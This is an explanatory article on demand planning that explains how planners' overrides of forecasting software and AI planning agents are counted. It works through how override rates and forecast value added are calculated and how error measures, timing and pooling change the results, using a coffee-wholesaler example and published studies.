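# Planner override rates and forecast value added as measures of human control

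## How planners and software share forecasts and orders

Demand planning means estimating how much of each product customers will buy, so that a company can order or make enough of it in time. Many manufacturers and retailers use a planning system, which is software that forecasts sales and then calculates what to order. Employees called planners review some of the results and may change them. Each change is called an override or an adjustment. The override rate is the share of the software's outputs that people change. Forecast value added (FVA) is the amount by which a change, or any other step in the process, reduces the forecast error. Companies can calculate both from records they already keep, which makes the two figures a tempting measure of how far a firm has handed its supply decisions to software.

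Companies track their products as stock keeping units (SKUs), such as a single size of one brand. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) studied three manufacturers and a retailer and noted that planners generally have too many SKUs to give each one individual attention. The software therefore makes a first forecast for every SKU, and people concentrate on the key products. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, cites a survey by Fildes and Petropoulos in which 55.6 percent of companies' forecasts combined statistics with judgment and 15.6 percent used judgment alone.

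### From sales history to a final forecast

Take a wholesaler that buys instant coffee from a supplier and sells it to shops. One of its SKUs is a 200-gram jar. At the start of June the planning system holds the sales for May, 1,100 jars, and the forecast it had made for May, 850 jars. A common method, exponential smoothing, moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest sales. If the company has set that part to one fifth, the sum is:

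new forecast = 0.2 × 1,100 + 0.8 × 850 = 900 jars

This is the baseline forecast, the planning system's figure before anyone changes it. The formula uses only the jar's own past sales and gives older months less weight, with 0.2 for May, 0.16 for April and 0.128 for March.

The planner has heard that a supermarket chain will sell the jar at half price in June, so she changes the forecast from 900 to 1,600. In the forecasting module of Microsoft's Dynamics 365, a business system, the edited cell turns bold, and the software keeps the original quantity beside the adjusted one. She can also raise the total for all the wholesaler's warehouses. If there are three, the software divides the extra 700 jars among them using a weight for each warehouse. One entry then alters three forecast lines, which is one of several things that complicate counting overrides.

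Other departments may have their own columns. In an exercise from SAP's *Incorporating Market Input*, written for users of its planning software, the sales, demand planner and consensus figures all equal the statistical forecast until someone types over one of them. A number entered in the sales column carries through to the next two, but a number entered in the consensus column stays unchanged whatever the earlier columns contain.

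The consensus forecast is usually agreed in a meeting. In the four companies that Fildes and colleagues observed, staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met to review the system's forecast alongside promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock levels, news of customers and recent forecast errors. They agreed a number, and the forecasters reported that senior managers did not change it afterwards. Elsewhere, managers can make later changes. The textbook chapter *Sales and operations planning* describes a monthly cycle with five steps. The departments pool their information, agree a consensus forecast, and plan supply to match it. Senior managers then meet and may adjust the outcome, with the finance department sometimes holding a veto. Top management settles the plans in a last meeting.

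Suppose someone at the wholesaler's meeting recalls that the chain's last half-price offer sold less than promised, and the group settles on 1,500 jars. The company acts on this final forecast. The software forecast 900 of those jars, and people added the other 600.

### From the forecast to an order

The next step turns the forecast into a stock target. One widespread method sets a reorder level, the amount of stock at which the company should order again. SAP's *Reorder Level Calculation* defines it as the safety stock plus the forecast demand during the replenishment lead time, the wait between ordering and delivery. Safety stock is a buffer against sales above the forecast. Amazon Business, Amazon's service for company buyers, gives a common formula for safety stock that multiplies a factor for the chosen service level by the standard deviation of daily sales and the square root of the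 lead time in days.

The coffee supplier delivers in nine days. Daily sales of the jar have a standard deviation of 20, and the wholesaler wants a 95 percent service level, for which the factor is about 1.65. The safety stock is 1.65 × 20 × 3 (the square root of nine days), or 99 jars, which the wholesaler rounds to 100. A final forecast of 1,500 for a 30-day month means 50 jars a day, or 450 over nine days, so the reorder level is 550. The warehouse holds only 490, so the planning system issues an order proposal, which states a quantity and a date. The wholesaler orders half a month's forecast at a time, so the proposal is for 750 jars, to be ordered today.

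With the baseline forecast of 30 jars a day, the reorder level would have been 370, and the system would have projected an order of 450 jars in four days. If the half-price offer then sold 50 jars a day, as the meeting expected, stock would reach 370 sooner than planned, and the warehouse would run out about a day and a half before the delivery. If the chain cancelled the offer, the 750 jars would arrive on top of 220 unsold ones, leaving the wholesaler with more than a month's supply.

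So the planner and her colleagues moved the order's date and raised its size by two thirds without editing the order proposal. Someone who looked only at the record of order proposals would see that this one went through unchanged.

A proposal becomes a purchase order when the company releases it to the supplier, a step Microsoft calls firming. Microsoft's *Firm planned orders* explains that a person can select and release orders by hand or the software can release them automatically. Before release, the planner can still change the 750 to, say, 900. Whether her edit is kept in the next planning run depends on the product. Microsoft advises users to mark any edited proposal as approved, because the next run ignores and overwrites edits to unapproved ones. Approval is otherwise optional. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, an older version of its planning product instead saves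 each forecast override and reapplies it in the next cycle.

Rejection can be short-lived too. In Dynamics 365, a planner who does not want the 750 jars can leave the proposal alone or set its status to "completed". In both cases the software deletes it at the next run, but that run uses the same stock and forecast, so it will normally produce the proposal again. To stop it for good, she has to change an input to the run, such as the forecast.

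### Settings and orders outside the system

The planner can also leave every forecast and proposal unedited and change the settings behind them. Suppose she distrusts the coffee supplier and doubles the safety stock to 200. The reorder level rises from 550 to 650, so the proposals come earlier, and she can accept each one unchanged because it already reflects her judgment. Or suppose she learns that a strike will lengthen delivery times from nine days to sixteen. Once she enters the new lead time, the safety stock becomes 1.65 × 20 × 4, or 132, the demand to cover becomes 800, and the reorder level rises to 932. One changed setting can affect orders more than many edited numbers, and its effect continues month after month.

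She can bypass the software altogether. Microsoft's *Planned orders (form)* shows that an older product, Dynamics AX 2012, let users create an order by hand without a proposal. That left an entry in the system, but a telephone call to the supplier may not. If she orders 750 jars by telephone and doesn't enter the order, the planning system still calculates from 490 jars in stock and proposes a second order, which she then has to reject.

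Work of this sort is common enough for advisers to warn about it. *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (Gibson, 2026) reports advice from the research firm Gartner that companies should check whether planners reduce manual workarounds and avoid going back to legacy tools. *Sales and operations planning* retells a case from Oliva and Watson, in which sales, operations and finance at an electronics manufacturer each made a forecast and shared information only through ad hoc spreadsheets and hallway conversations. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) describes most supply chains as still dependent on people who interpret the software's outputs and act on them across disconnected systems. Metzger works for SAP, which sells software to connect such systems, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, though it fits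 the other accounts.

### Why companies keep the planner

The usual reason, as in the coffee example, is that a formula based only on past sales cannot predict an event that those sales don't reflect. *Demand Forecasting in the Presence of Systematic Events* (2019) cites earlier work by Webby and O'Connor for the view that such contextual information is the main reason judgment can beat a statistical model. Promotions are the standard example. Strikes, factory closures and shortages are examples on the supply side. A firm that expects to run short has to decide which customers go without, and it can't make that decision from sales history.

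The textbook chapter *Human judgment* calls promotions an increasingly outdated argument for having people adjust forecasts, because a company can record each promotion's discount, length and advertising and put them into a model, and good models of this kind exist. The chapter finds a stronger case in knowledge that is hard to write down, such as a salesperson's sense of a customer's mood. It also points to interactions, where the effect of one influence on demand depends on another. Ten influences form 45 possible pairs and 120 possible triples, too many for a model to test easily, but an experienced person may be able to pick out the few that matter.

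At the retailer in the study by Fildes and colleagues, repeating the last period's sales gave a better forecast than the planning system did. The researchers suggested that staff who overrode the system may have been making up for poor software more than adding information about the market. Planners also change forecasts to suit targets and bonuses.

A company that wants a person to be accountable for stockouts also has a reason to keep a planner, even if she seldom improves the forecast. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (2022), which includes a forecasting project for a car-industry supplier, treats forecasting models as tools, however accurate, and holds planners responsible for decisions regardless of the forecast.

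### From exponential smoothing to AI agents

The four companies in the 2006 study mainly used exponential smoothing. Machine learning, which can fit patterns across many products and use inputs such as prices and promotions, has since been replacing it. Gartner (2025) expected 70 percent of large organisations to use AI-based forecasting by 2030. By 2026 vendors were selling AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. On 28 April AWS (2026) released Amazon Connect Decisions, whose agents assemble consensus forecasts, draw up supply plans and sort through thousands of warnings to find the few that need attention. AWS writes in its *Amazon Connect Decisions FAQs* that "Your team decides". Planners accept, reject or modify the recommendations, and the agents carry out the ones planners approve.

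That division of labour shifts with use, even by the vendor's own description. Amazon says that when a planner adjusts a forecast, the agent applies the reasoning to similar products, and that over time routine exceptions begin to resolve automatically. At the wholesaler, one correction to the 200-gram jar might then alter the forecast for the 100-gram jar, which no planner had opened. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on a large language model that takes over the planner's own step. It revises the baseline forecast and must support each change with evidence.

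Most companies are far from leaving the whole cycle to such tools. Gartner (2026) judged in May that most planning agents on sale answered questions and made recommendations, and that few products could generate, choose and execute a plan without a person. According to Gibson, Gartner forecasts that in 2030 only 5 percent of organisations with some planning automation will make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously.

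### Delegation and control

Delegation is the extent to which software makes decisions without a person's judgment affecting the result, while control is people's ability to notice a wrong output and change what happens.

In June the coffee order was hardly delegated at all, since the meeting set two fifths of the forecast. In July there is no promotion, the baseline forecast looks reasonable, and the planner releases the order proposal unchanged, so the record shows no override. She may have checked the promotion calendar, called the supplier and concluded that the software's figure was right, in which case she made the decision herself. Or she may have selected four thousand proposals and released them with one click. The record is the same in both cases, although she delegated far more in the second.

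A wholesaler might delegate every coffee order to software and still have good control, if someone with the authority to step in hears in time when sales run far from the forecast. Frequent editing doesn't guarantee control, because planners might change numbers all day and miss the ones that are badly wrong. Control also depends on when a planner finds a mistake. She can easily correct an order before it goes out, but she may be able to do very little five days later, when the jars are on a lorry.

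At the retailer that Fildes and colleagues studied, staff left 92 percent of the software's forecasts in one product group unchanged. Whether the firm had handed over the decision to the software depends on whether staff looked at those forecasts, whether they would have recognised a bad one, and whether they had already influenced the numbers in some other way.

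## How override rates are counted

The override rate is a fraction:

override rate = outputs that a person changed ÷ outputs that a person could have changed

At the retailer where staff left 92 percent of one product group's forecasts unchanged, the override rate for that group was 8 percent. Both the numerator and the denominator depend on analysts' choices. Analysts have to decide whether a week's forecast for one SKU is one output or seven, how large a change must be to count as an override, and whether to include forecasts that nobody looked at. The planning system also revises its own forecasts as new sales come in, so the rate depends on when the company saves them.

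In *FVA*, Gilliland (2013) says a company needs to save the software's forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for every item and every week, so 100 items over 52 weeks make 5,200 records. The override rate is the share of records in which the two forecasts differ. If a consensus meeting and an executive approval follow the planner's review, the company needs another column for each to tell who made a change. A log of order proposals also needs each order's date, since a planner can move an order without changing its size.

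### One month's log

Suppose the coffee wholesaler's planning system issues 1,000 order proposals in a month, worth £2 million and covering 400 SKUs. The planner opens 200 of them, changes 100 of those, and releases the other 800 in bulk. She adds a few cartons to 30 orders to fill a pallet, which raises each by less than 5 percent. She raises another 30 and cuts 10, all by more than 5 percent. She moves 20 to a different day without changing the quantity, and she rejects 10.

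| What the analyst counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any change, out of all proposals | 100 ÷ 1,000 | 10% |
| Any change, out of the proposals she opened | 100 ÷ 200 | 50% |
| Only edits to quantity of 5 percent or more, out of all proposals | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| SKUs with at least one change | 60 ÷ 400 | 15% |
| Value of the proposals she changed | £600,000 ÷ £2 million | 30% |
| Value she added or removed | £140,000 ÷ £2 million | 7% |
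| Orders that differ from the software's first proposal | 250 ÷ 1,000 | 25% |

The 10 percent and the 50 percent describe the same work. The review share, the share of outputs that a person looks at before they take effect, connects them. Here it is 20 percent, and 20 percent of 50 percent is 10 percent. If the overall rate falls to 5 percent next month, the planner may have opened half as many proposals, or opened just as many and agreed with more of them. In slides on order recommendations, Imdahl, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, shows an adjustment rate of 3.5 percent and points out that planners may still have to review every recommendation. If they do, the first two rows of the table give the same figure.

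Some companies report a touchless rate instead, which has the same ambiguity. For this log, it is 90 percent if "touchless" means that nobody changed the proposal and 80 percent if it means that nobody opened it.

The override rates by value are higher than the rate by count because the planner spends her time on the expensive orders. The proposals she changed make up 30 percent of the month's spending, but her edits added £90,000 and removed £50,000, which together equal only 7 percent of it. Total spending rose by just 2 percent because the cuts offset part of the increases.

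The last row overstates what she did. The planning system recalculated its proposals every night, and by the time of release it had revised 150 of those she never changed. Comparing the first version with the purchase order counts those revisions as hers. Saving each proposal just before she opens it avoids this mistake, but by then the proposal already includes any change she made to the forecast, so an order like the one for 750 jars of coffee is wrongly counted as untouched.

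The override rate also depends on the length of the period each forecast covers. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied 30 million forecasts at a European retailer, each for one SKU in one shop on one day. Planners adjusted roughly 5 percent of them, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. Counted by week for each SKU and shop, the rate would be between 5 percent, if planners always changed a whole week at a time, and 35 percent, if they never changed more than one day in the same week. The 5 percent therefore can't be compared directly with a rate from a company that forecasts by the week or month.

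Counting over longer periods can also hide overrides. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* covers 19,417 item-store combinations in a supermarket chain, where store managers regularly brought orders forward from busy days to quieter ones. Each such move appears in a daily log as two changes, an increase on the quiet day and a cut on the busy one, but may not appear in a weekly log at all.

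A forecast for December also exists in several versions, one for each month the software produced it. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites research by Broeke and colleagues in which adjustments tended to become larger, and more often upward, as the date of sale approached. A company that saves its forecasts three months ahead will therefore record different overrides from one that saves them a week ahead. Persistent edits can also be counted more than once. If a planner changes December's figure in September and the software reapplies the change in October and November, as the older AWS product does, the three monthly snapshots contain three overrides from one decision.

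### Rates at four companies

The most detailed published rates come from Fildes and colleagues' study of three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers forecast monthly and the retailer weekly.

| Company | Forecasts | SKUs | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 5,165 | 213 | 63% |
| Food | 2,360 | 296 | 92% |
| Household products | 2,803 | 244 | 61% |
| Retailer, first product group | 12,400 | 191 | 14% |
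| Retailer, second product group | 43,340 | 592 | 8% |
| All together | 66,068 | 1,536 | 19% |

The pooled override rate is 19 percent, which is not close to any of the five separate rates. It mostly reflects the retailer's habits, because the retailer supplied 84 percent of the forecasts. The plain average of the five rates is about 48 percent, which gives the food company's 2,360 forecasts the same weight as the retailer's 43,340. The pooled rate measures how often someone changed a forecast in this collection, and the plain average describes a typical row of the table. Neither is a good estimate for a company outside the table.

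These percentages come from a 2006 working paper. The abstract of the journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), describes the same design of four companies and more than 60,000 forecasts but gives no adjustment rates. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), a magazine article about the research, gives rates of 91 percent for the food manufacturer and about 8 percent for the retailer, close to the working paper's figures.

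The article also puts the average share of forecasts changed at 75 percent, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures, and doesn't show the calculation. The three manufacturers alone average 72 percent. The pooled rate for all 60,000 forecasts must be far below 75 percent, because most of them belong to a retailer that changed very few. Quoting 75 percent as the rate for the whole collection overstates it by a factor of four.

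The article adds that the retailer made over 26,000 forecasts a week, of which the working paper's two product groups account for roughly 540. If the researchers had collected them all, and staff had changed 8 percent of them throughout, the study's pooled rate would have been about 8 percent instead of 19, even though nobody at the companies would have behaved differently.

Four forecasters handled those 26,000 forecasts, or 6,500 each. In a 40-hour week with no meetings, that allows about 22 seconds per forecast. They almost certainly left most of them unopened, so their override rate among the forecasts they reviewed must have been well above 8 percent. The published rates all use the total number of forecasts as the denominator, and the number that staff reviewed is missing.

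The researchers also excluded some outputs from both the numerator and the denominator. They dropped SKUs without a continuous history and cases in which sales or the software's forecast fell below 10 units. They also dropped cases in which either forecast was zero, because they thought these reflected special circumstances such as a product's withdrawal. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of accuracy, but they affect the count of overrides. For example, the data omit cases in which a planner cut a forecast to zero because a customer had stopped buying, although this is the largest downward override possible.

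### Size and direction

A frequency treats a few extra cartons and a doubled order alike. To measure size, Fildes and colleagues divided each change by the baseline forecast:

relative adjustment = 100 × (final forecast − baseline forecast) ÷ baseline forecast

Raising the coffee jar's forecast from 900 to 1,500 is an increase of 67 percent. The scale is lopsided, because a planner can't cut a forecast by more than 100 percent but can raise it without limit. Moving the forecast back to 900 would be a cut of only 40 percent, although the difference is the same 600 jars.

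Upward and downward overrides need separate rates. In the wholesaler's log, the planner raised 6 percent of the proposals, cut or rejected 2 percent, and changed the date of another 2 percent. The manufacturers in the 2006 study raised 38 percent of their forecasts, lowered 32 percent, and left 30 percent unchanged. The retailer raised about 5 percent and lowered 4 percent.

The retailer's staff changed far fewer forecasts but made bigger changes. Their median increase was 33 percent and their median cut 27 percent, against 20 and 14 percent at the manufacturers. The means are much higher than the medians. At the manufacturers, a few very large changes pull the mean increase up to 58 percent, so a company that reports only the mean will make its planners look bolder than they usually are. Multiplying how often planners changed forecasts by the mean size of their changes gives a rough combined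 measure. By that measure, planners moved the average forecast by about 29 percent of its baseline at the manufacturers and 5 percent at the retailer.

Published figures for the direction of overrides don't always come with a denominator. Fahimnia and colleagues report, from a collection of datasets, that forecasters adjusted over 56 percent of forecasts upwards. If that means 56 percent of all forecasts, the companies edited nearly every one. If it means 56 percent of the changed forecasts, the result is ordinary, since increases made up 54 percent of the changes at the manufacturers in the 2006 study and 56 percent at the retailer.

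### What companies report about themselves

Surveys reach more companies than case studies do, but they collect estimates rather than logs. In the 1990s, Sanders and Manrodt's survey of 500 American corporations, *Forecasting Practices in US Corporations*, found that people frequently adjusted quantitative forecasts. For *Against your better judgment* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin asked 120 forecasters, most of them American, to divide their forecasts by method. On average, 33 percent were adjusted statistical forecasts, 18 percent were averages of a statistical and a judgmental forecast, 25 percent were purely statistical and 25 percent were purely judgmental.

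The override rate implied by those answers again depends on the denominator. Purely judgmental forecasts have no baseline to override. Excluding them leaves the forecasts that software had a part in, and people adjusted about 44 percent of those. Averaging is harder to classify because it changes the software's figure nearly every time, but under a fixed rule. Counting it as an override raises the rate to 67 percent.

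These are also averages over people, so a respondent who forecast a single item counts as much as one who forecast 34 million. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a later synthesis of surveys in which around 40 percent of responses reported adjusted statistical forecasts, and a study by Franses and Legerstee that found adjustment rates of around 90 percent at a pharmaceutical company. The pharmaceutical company in the 2006 study changed 63 percent, so rates can differ widely even between two firms in the same industry.

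### Overrides that leave no record

All of these rates include only changes recorded where the analyst looks. The largest gap is changes to settings. Suppose the wholesaler's planner had also doubled the safety stock on some of her SKUs, and those SKUs produced 120 of the 900 proposals she left unchanged. Her judgment would have affected 220 proposals that month, or 22 percent, but the override rate calculated from the log would still be 10 percent. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment at a chain selling spare parts on whether merchants should be able to override the inputs to a forecast. A count of edited forecasts would miss such changes.

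Work done outside the planning software can make the override count too high or too low. If a planner exports 400 forecasts to a spreadsheet, corrects 20 and uploads the whole file, a log that counts uploaded lines shows 400 overrides, while one that counts only changed figures shows 20. If she orders straight from the spreadsheet, the log may show no overrides. If she orders by telephone and never enters the order, the software proposes a duplicate, and the log records her rejection of it as one override but omits her original decision to order.

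Other people may change the forecast after the planner has finished. In the survey of 120 forecasters, 57 percent said that senior managers changed their forecasts, and in 29 percent of cases the managers did so without consulting them. If the company saves its "final" forecast when the planner submits it, those changes are not counted. Saving it later can hide the planner's override. In the experiments in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025), a planner could revise an AI system's forecast, and a supervisor then chose which version to use. When the supervisor chooses the AI's version, the first and last figures match, so comparing them shows no override even though two people made a judgment.

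Software can also produce differences that look like overrides. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* describes an agent that revises the baseline forecast. With such an agent, a gap between the baseline and the final forecast doesn't prove that a person changed it, so a usable log has to record who or what made each change.

One remedy is to ignore the edit log and compare what people did with what the software proposed. Fransoo and Wiers (2008), in *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, did this for a system that proposes production plans. The planners largely neglected its proposals, more so when the planning problem was more complex. The method can detect orders placed by telephone or spreadsheet if they reach the company's purchasing records, but it can't detect a changed setting, because the software's proposals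 already reflect the change.

### Recording the reason

Recording a reason for each change would help an analyst separate changes made to fill a pallet from those prompted by a strike warning. In the survey, 69 percent of forecasters said they documented their reasons. Fildes and Goodwin doubted how much that meant, because in the companies they observed, many reasons were in unintelligible shorthand and none were in searchable categories. They also recruited nearly all their respondents at forecasting conferences, where people probably care more than most about keeping good records, so the true share may be lower.

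Asking planners for a reason also changes the override rate. Fildes and Goodwin cite an experiment in which Goodwin had people justify their adjustments in writing, and unnecessary and damaging changes fell from 85 percent to 35 percent. A company that adds a compulsory reason box to its planning system may therefore see overrides drop the next month, with the same software and planners. Some planners may also move their changes into settings and spreadsheets, where no box appears.

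Banks have gone further with a similar problem, which arises when staff override the ratings that statistical models give borrowers. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, writes that banks usually govern these overrides strictly and record them carefully, partly because someone could use them to hide how risky a loan is. He still finds it unclear how many overrides a bank should expect. He proposes calculating the model's natural error rate, which depends on how well it separates sound borrowers from risky ones, and judging the override rate against that. An override rate of 8 percent might then be too low for a poor model and too high for an excellent one.

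Demand planners can check their adjustments sooner than bankers can, because they usually learn within weeks how much customers bought. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), an interview study of the harm that forecasts can do, repeats a suggestion by Shmueli and Lichtendahl that organisations save each adjustment and compare it with the original forecast once the actual figures arrive. In the survey of 120 forecasters, only 53 percent said they ever reviewed whether adjustments made their forecasts more accurate.

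## How forecast value added is calculated

To check whether an adjustment made a forecast more accurate, a company needs only a subtraction, which it can make as soon as it knows what it sold:

forecast value added = average forecast error before a step − average forecast error after it

A positive figure means the step made the forecast more accurate. The step may be a planner's override, a consensus meeting, a senior manager's late change or the software's calculation. Companies usually express the error as a percentage of sales, so the result is in percentage points.

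The method comes from Michael Gilliland, who for many years marketed forecasting software at SAS. Gilliland (2023), in *20 Years of FVA*, says its purpose is to find waste, meaning activities that fail to improve accuracy or reduce bias. He compares it to a drug trial, with a forecast that takes no effort to make as the placebo. SAS has a commercial interest in any finding that people make the software's forecasts worse. But the method also compares the software's forecasts with the placebo, and sometimes they are no better.

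### The stairstep report

The usual placebo is the naive forecast, which assumes that next month's sales will equal this month's. Gilliland sets out the results in what he calls a stairstep report, with one row for each step. Gilliland gives this example:

| Step | Average error | FVA against the naive forecast | FVA against the software's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 50% | – | – |
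| Software's forecast | 40% | +10 points | – |
| Final forecast | 42% | +8 points | −2 points |

The software gained 10 points and the planners then lost 2 of them, so the planners' step has an FVA of minus 2 points. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would see an 8-point gain and might give the planners some of the credit.

Some companies report accuracy instead of error, in which case forecast value added is the accuracy after a step minus the accuracy before it. Gilliland's *What Management Must Know About Forecasting* includes a report in which accuracy is 60 percent for the naive forecast, 70 percent for the software and 65 percent after an analyst's override. Subtracting in the order used for error would show the analyst's 5-point loss as a gain.

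The coffee wholesaler can make the same report for its 200-gram jar. Suppose shops bought 1,250 jars in June. The naive forecast for June is May's sales.

| Step | Forecast | Error in jars | Error | FVA against the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 1,100 | 150 | 12% | – |
| Software | 900 | 350 | 28% | −16 points |
| Planner | 1,600 | 350 | 28% | 0 |
| Meeting | 1,500 | 250 | 20% | +8 points |

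The planner raised the forecast by 700 jars, but her forecast value added was zero because the software's forecast had been 350 jars too low and hers was 350 too high. The meeting added 8 points by reversing a small part of her increase. The naive forecast was the most accurate, largely by accident, since it contained no information about the half-price offer.

A step's score also depends on its place in the sequence. If a salesperson had entered 1,500 before the planner opened the forecast, a planner who knew the same facts would have had nothing to correct and would have scored zero. Vandeput's *Data Science for Supply Chain Forecasting* (2021) similarly says that each successive team finds it harder to improve a forecast that others have already reviewed. A low score for the last step therefore doesn't show that the people doing it know less.

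The choice of naive forecast also matters. Gilliland describes a company that sells 1,000 units in the last week of the year and 100 in the first week of the next. Repeating the latest figure would have the supply chain prepare for 1,000 a week and then cut back to 100. He suggests that a company looking for a simple forecast it could use should consider a moving average, simple exponential smoothing or the sales of the same period a year earlier. Changing the naive forecast changes the software's score but not the planners' minus 2, because their score compares the final forecast only with the software's. For the same reason, planners can earn a positive FVA just by correcting poor software forecasts. At the retailer where repeating last period's sales beat the planning system, staff could have improved on the system's forecasts and still done worse than the naive one.

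### Ways of averaging the error

Everything so far has treated "average error" as if there were only one. The most common measure in industry is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. It divides each forecast's error by the actual sales, ignores whether the error was too high or too low, and takes the plain average of the percentages:

MAPE = average of (100 × |actual − forecast| ÷ actual)

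A product that sells ten units a month counts as much as one that sells ten thousand. The volume-weighted form adds up all the errors first and divides once:

weighted MAPE = 100 × sum of |actual − forecast| ÷ sum of actual sales

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, propose a relative measure. For each product they divide the mean absolute error of the final forecasts by the mean absolute error of the software's forecasts. A ratio of 0.8 means that people removed a fifth of the error. They then combine the ratios with a geometric mean:

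average relative error = exp(Σ n ln r ÷ Σ n)

Here r is a product's ratio and n is its number of adjusted forecasts. A result below 1 means that the adjustments helped. The geometric mean is suitable because halving the error on one product (0.5) and doubling it on another (2) should cancel out. The geometric mean of those two ratios is 1, whereas their ordinary average is 1.25, which would suggest a loss.

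The three measures can give different results for the same planner. Suppose that in one month she changes the forecasts for the 200-gram jar and a gift tin that hardly sells.

| | Actual sales | Software's forecast | Final forecast | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Gift tin | 10 | 14 | 16 | 4 (40%) | 6 (60%) |

MAPE rises from 30 to 35 percent, so her FVA is minus 5 points. Weighted MAPE falls from 20.2 to 10.5 percent, which makes her FVA plus 9.7 points. The ratios are 0.5 for the jar and 1.5 for the tin, and their geometric mean is about 0.87, so by the relative measure she cut the error by 13 percent. She improved one forecast by 100 jars and worsened the other by 2 tins, and a company that uses MAPE would tell her to stop. (A real calculation of the relative measure needs more than one month. Davydenko and Fildes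 found that a distortion in it becomes negligible once each product has more than four forecasts.)

In real data, the sign of FVA can depend on the error measure. Davydenko and Fildes analyzed 4,779 adjusted forecasts from a maker of household and personal care goods, an extended set of data from one of the companies in Fildes and colleagues' 2009 article. The adjustments raised the MAPE from 47.9 to 56.9 percent, an FVA of minus 9 points, or minus 2.7 points with the most extreme 2 percent of errors removed. But they lowered the median percentage error from 25 to 20 percent, an FVA of plus 5 points. By Davydenko and Fildes's own measure, the adjustments reduced the error by about 10 percent.

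The gap arises partly because percentage errors become enormous when actual sales are small, and partly because MAPE works against planners who raise forecasts. MAPE is also undefined when sales are zero. Suppose the software forecasts 100 and a planner raises it to 150. If sales turn out to be 200, she has removed 50 units of error, which is 25 percent of sales. If sales turn out to be 50, she has added 50 units of error, which is 100 percent of sales. If both outcomes were equally common, her average FVA would be minus 37.5 points, even though she removed as many units of error as she added. MAPE is biased towards cuts, so a company that ranks its planners by it will favour the pessimists. Davydenko and Fildes repeat an example from Kolassa and Schutz in which demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 50. The best forecast is 30 if every unit of error counts the same, but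 a forecast of 22 gets a better MAPE.

The relative measure also has a drawback, because it ignores sales volume, so the tin in the example counts as much as the jar. It is therefore useful for judging whether planners tend to help on a typical product. Weighted MAPE is better for judging how much error they removed from the company's total, and weighting by price or margin instead of units brings it closer to what the errors cost. Plain MAPE is poorly suited to either purpose when the range includes slow sellers. Davydenko and Fildes expected most organisations to keep it anyway, and advised forecasters to produce forecasts that score well on the company's measure while using a better one to see how the forecasts are performing.

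### Timing, level of detail and chance

Like the override rate, FVA depends on when the company saves its forecasts, even with an agreed measure. If the planner learned of the June offer in late May, FVA calculated from forecasts saved three months ahead would leave out any adjustment she made for it. If the supplier delivers in nine days, the wholesaler should use the forecast in force about nine days before the jars had to arrive, because a later improvement couldn't have changed the order.

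All the forecasts in one comparison must also be made on the same date. At the start of May the software forecast June sales of 850 jars, and it automatically raised that to 900 once May's sales came in. Comparing the planner's forecast of 1,600 with the older figure would make the software's error 400 jars instead of 350, giving her 4 points of FVA for a correction the software had made.

The sign of FVA can depend on the level of detail at which error is measured. Measured on the total for all warehouses, the June meeting and the planner together cut the error from 28 to 20 percent, an FVA of plus 8. Suppose the software splits every forecast equally among three warehouses, so each gets 300 jars in the baseline and 500 in the final forecast. The supermarket chain's shops all draw on one warehouse, which ships 700 jars, while the others ship 350 and 200. The baseline's errors are 400, 50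 and 100 jars, or 44 percent of sales. The final forecast's errors are 200, 150 and 300, or 52 percent, so the FVA is minus 8. People were right that the offer would raise sales, but most of the extra jars were forecast for warehouses that didn't serve the chain. It makes sense to measure FVA at the level at which the company places its orders.

Averages across products can mislead too. Gilliland reports that at Newell Rubbermaid, a consumer goods company, the software beat the naive forecast by 5 points on average but did considerably worse on many individual items. The company's analysts found these items by plotting the FVA of every item in a histogram. Vandeput advises calculating FVA separately for business units that have different customers and information.

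Chance is harder to deal with. A planner whose changes are pure guesswork, equally likely to help or harm in any month, has about a 19 percent chance of helping in at least eight months out of twelve. In a team of twenty such planners, about four would end the year with that record, and a manager might well hold them up as examples. Having thousands of SKUs helps less than it seems to, because one heatwave can lower sales of every hot drink in the same month and make all the downward overrides on them look skilful. A company therefore needs many months of data as well as many products, and both Gilliland and Vandeput warn against relying on small differences or single periods.

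### Accuracy and bias

A forecast is biased if it is usually too high or usually too low. The usual measure of bias is the mean forecast error, which keeps the sign of each error, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. MAPE and similar measures drop the signs, so they can't detect bias.

Suppose the software's forecast for a product alternates between 100 jars too high one month and 100 too low the next. Planners smooth this out but prefer to err high, so their final forecast is 80 jars too high every month. The average size of the error falls from 100 jars to 80, so FVA for accuracy is positive, but the bias rises from zero to 80. A factory that made the planners' forecast amount each month without deducting leftovers would have 480 spare jars after six months, whereas the software's errors would have cancelled out.

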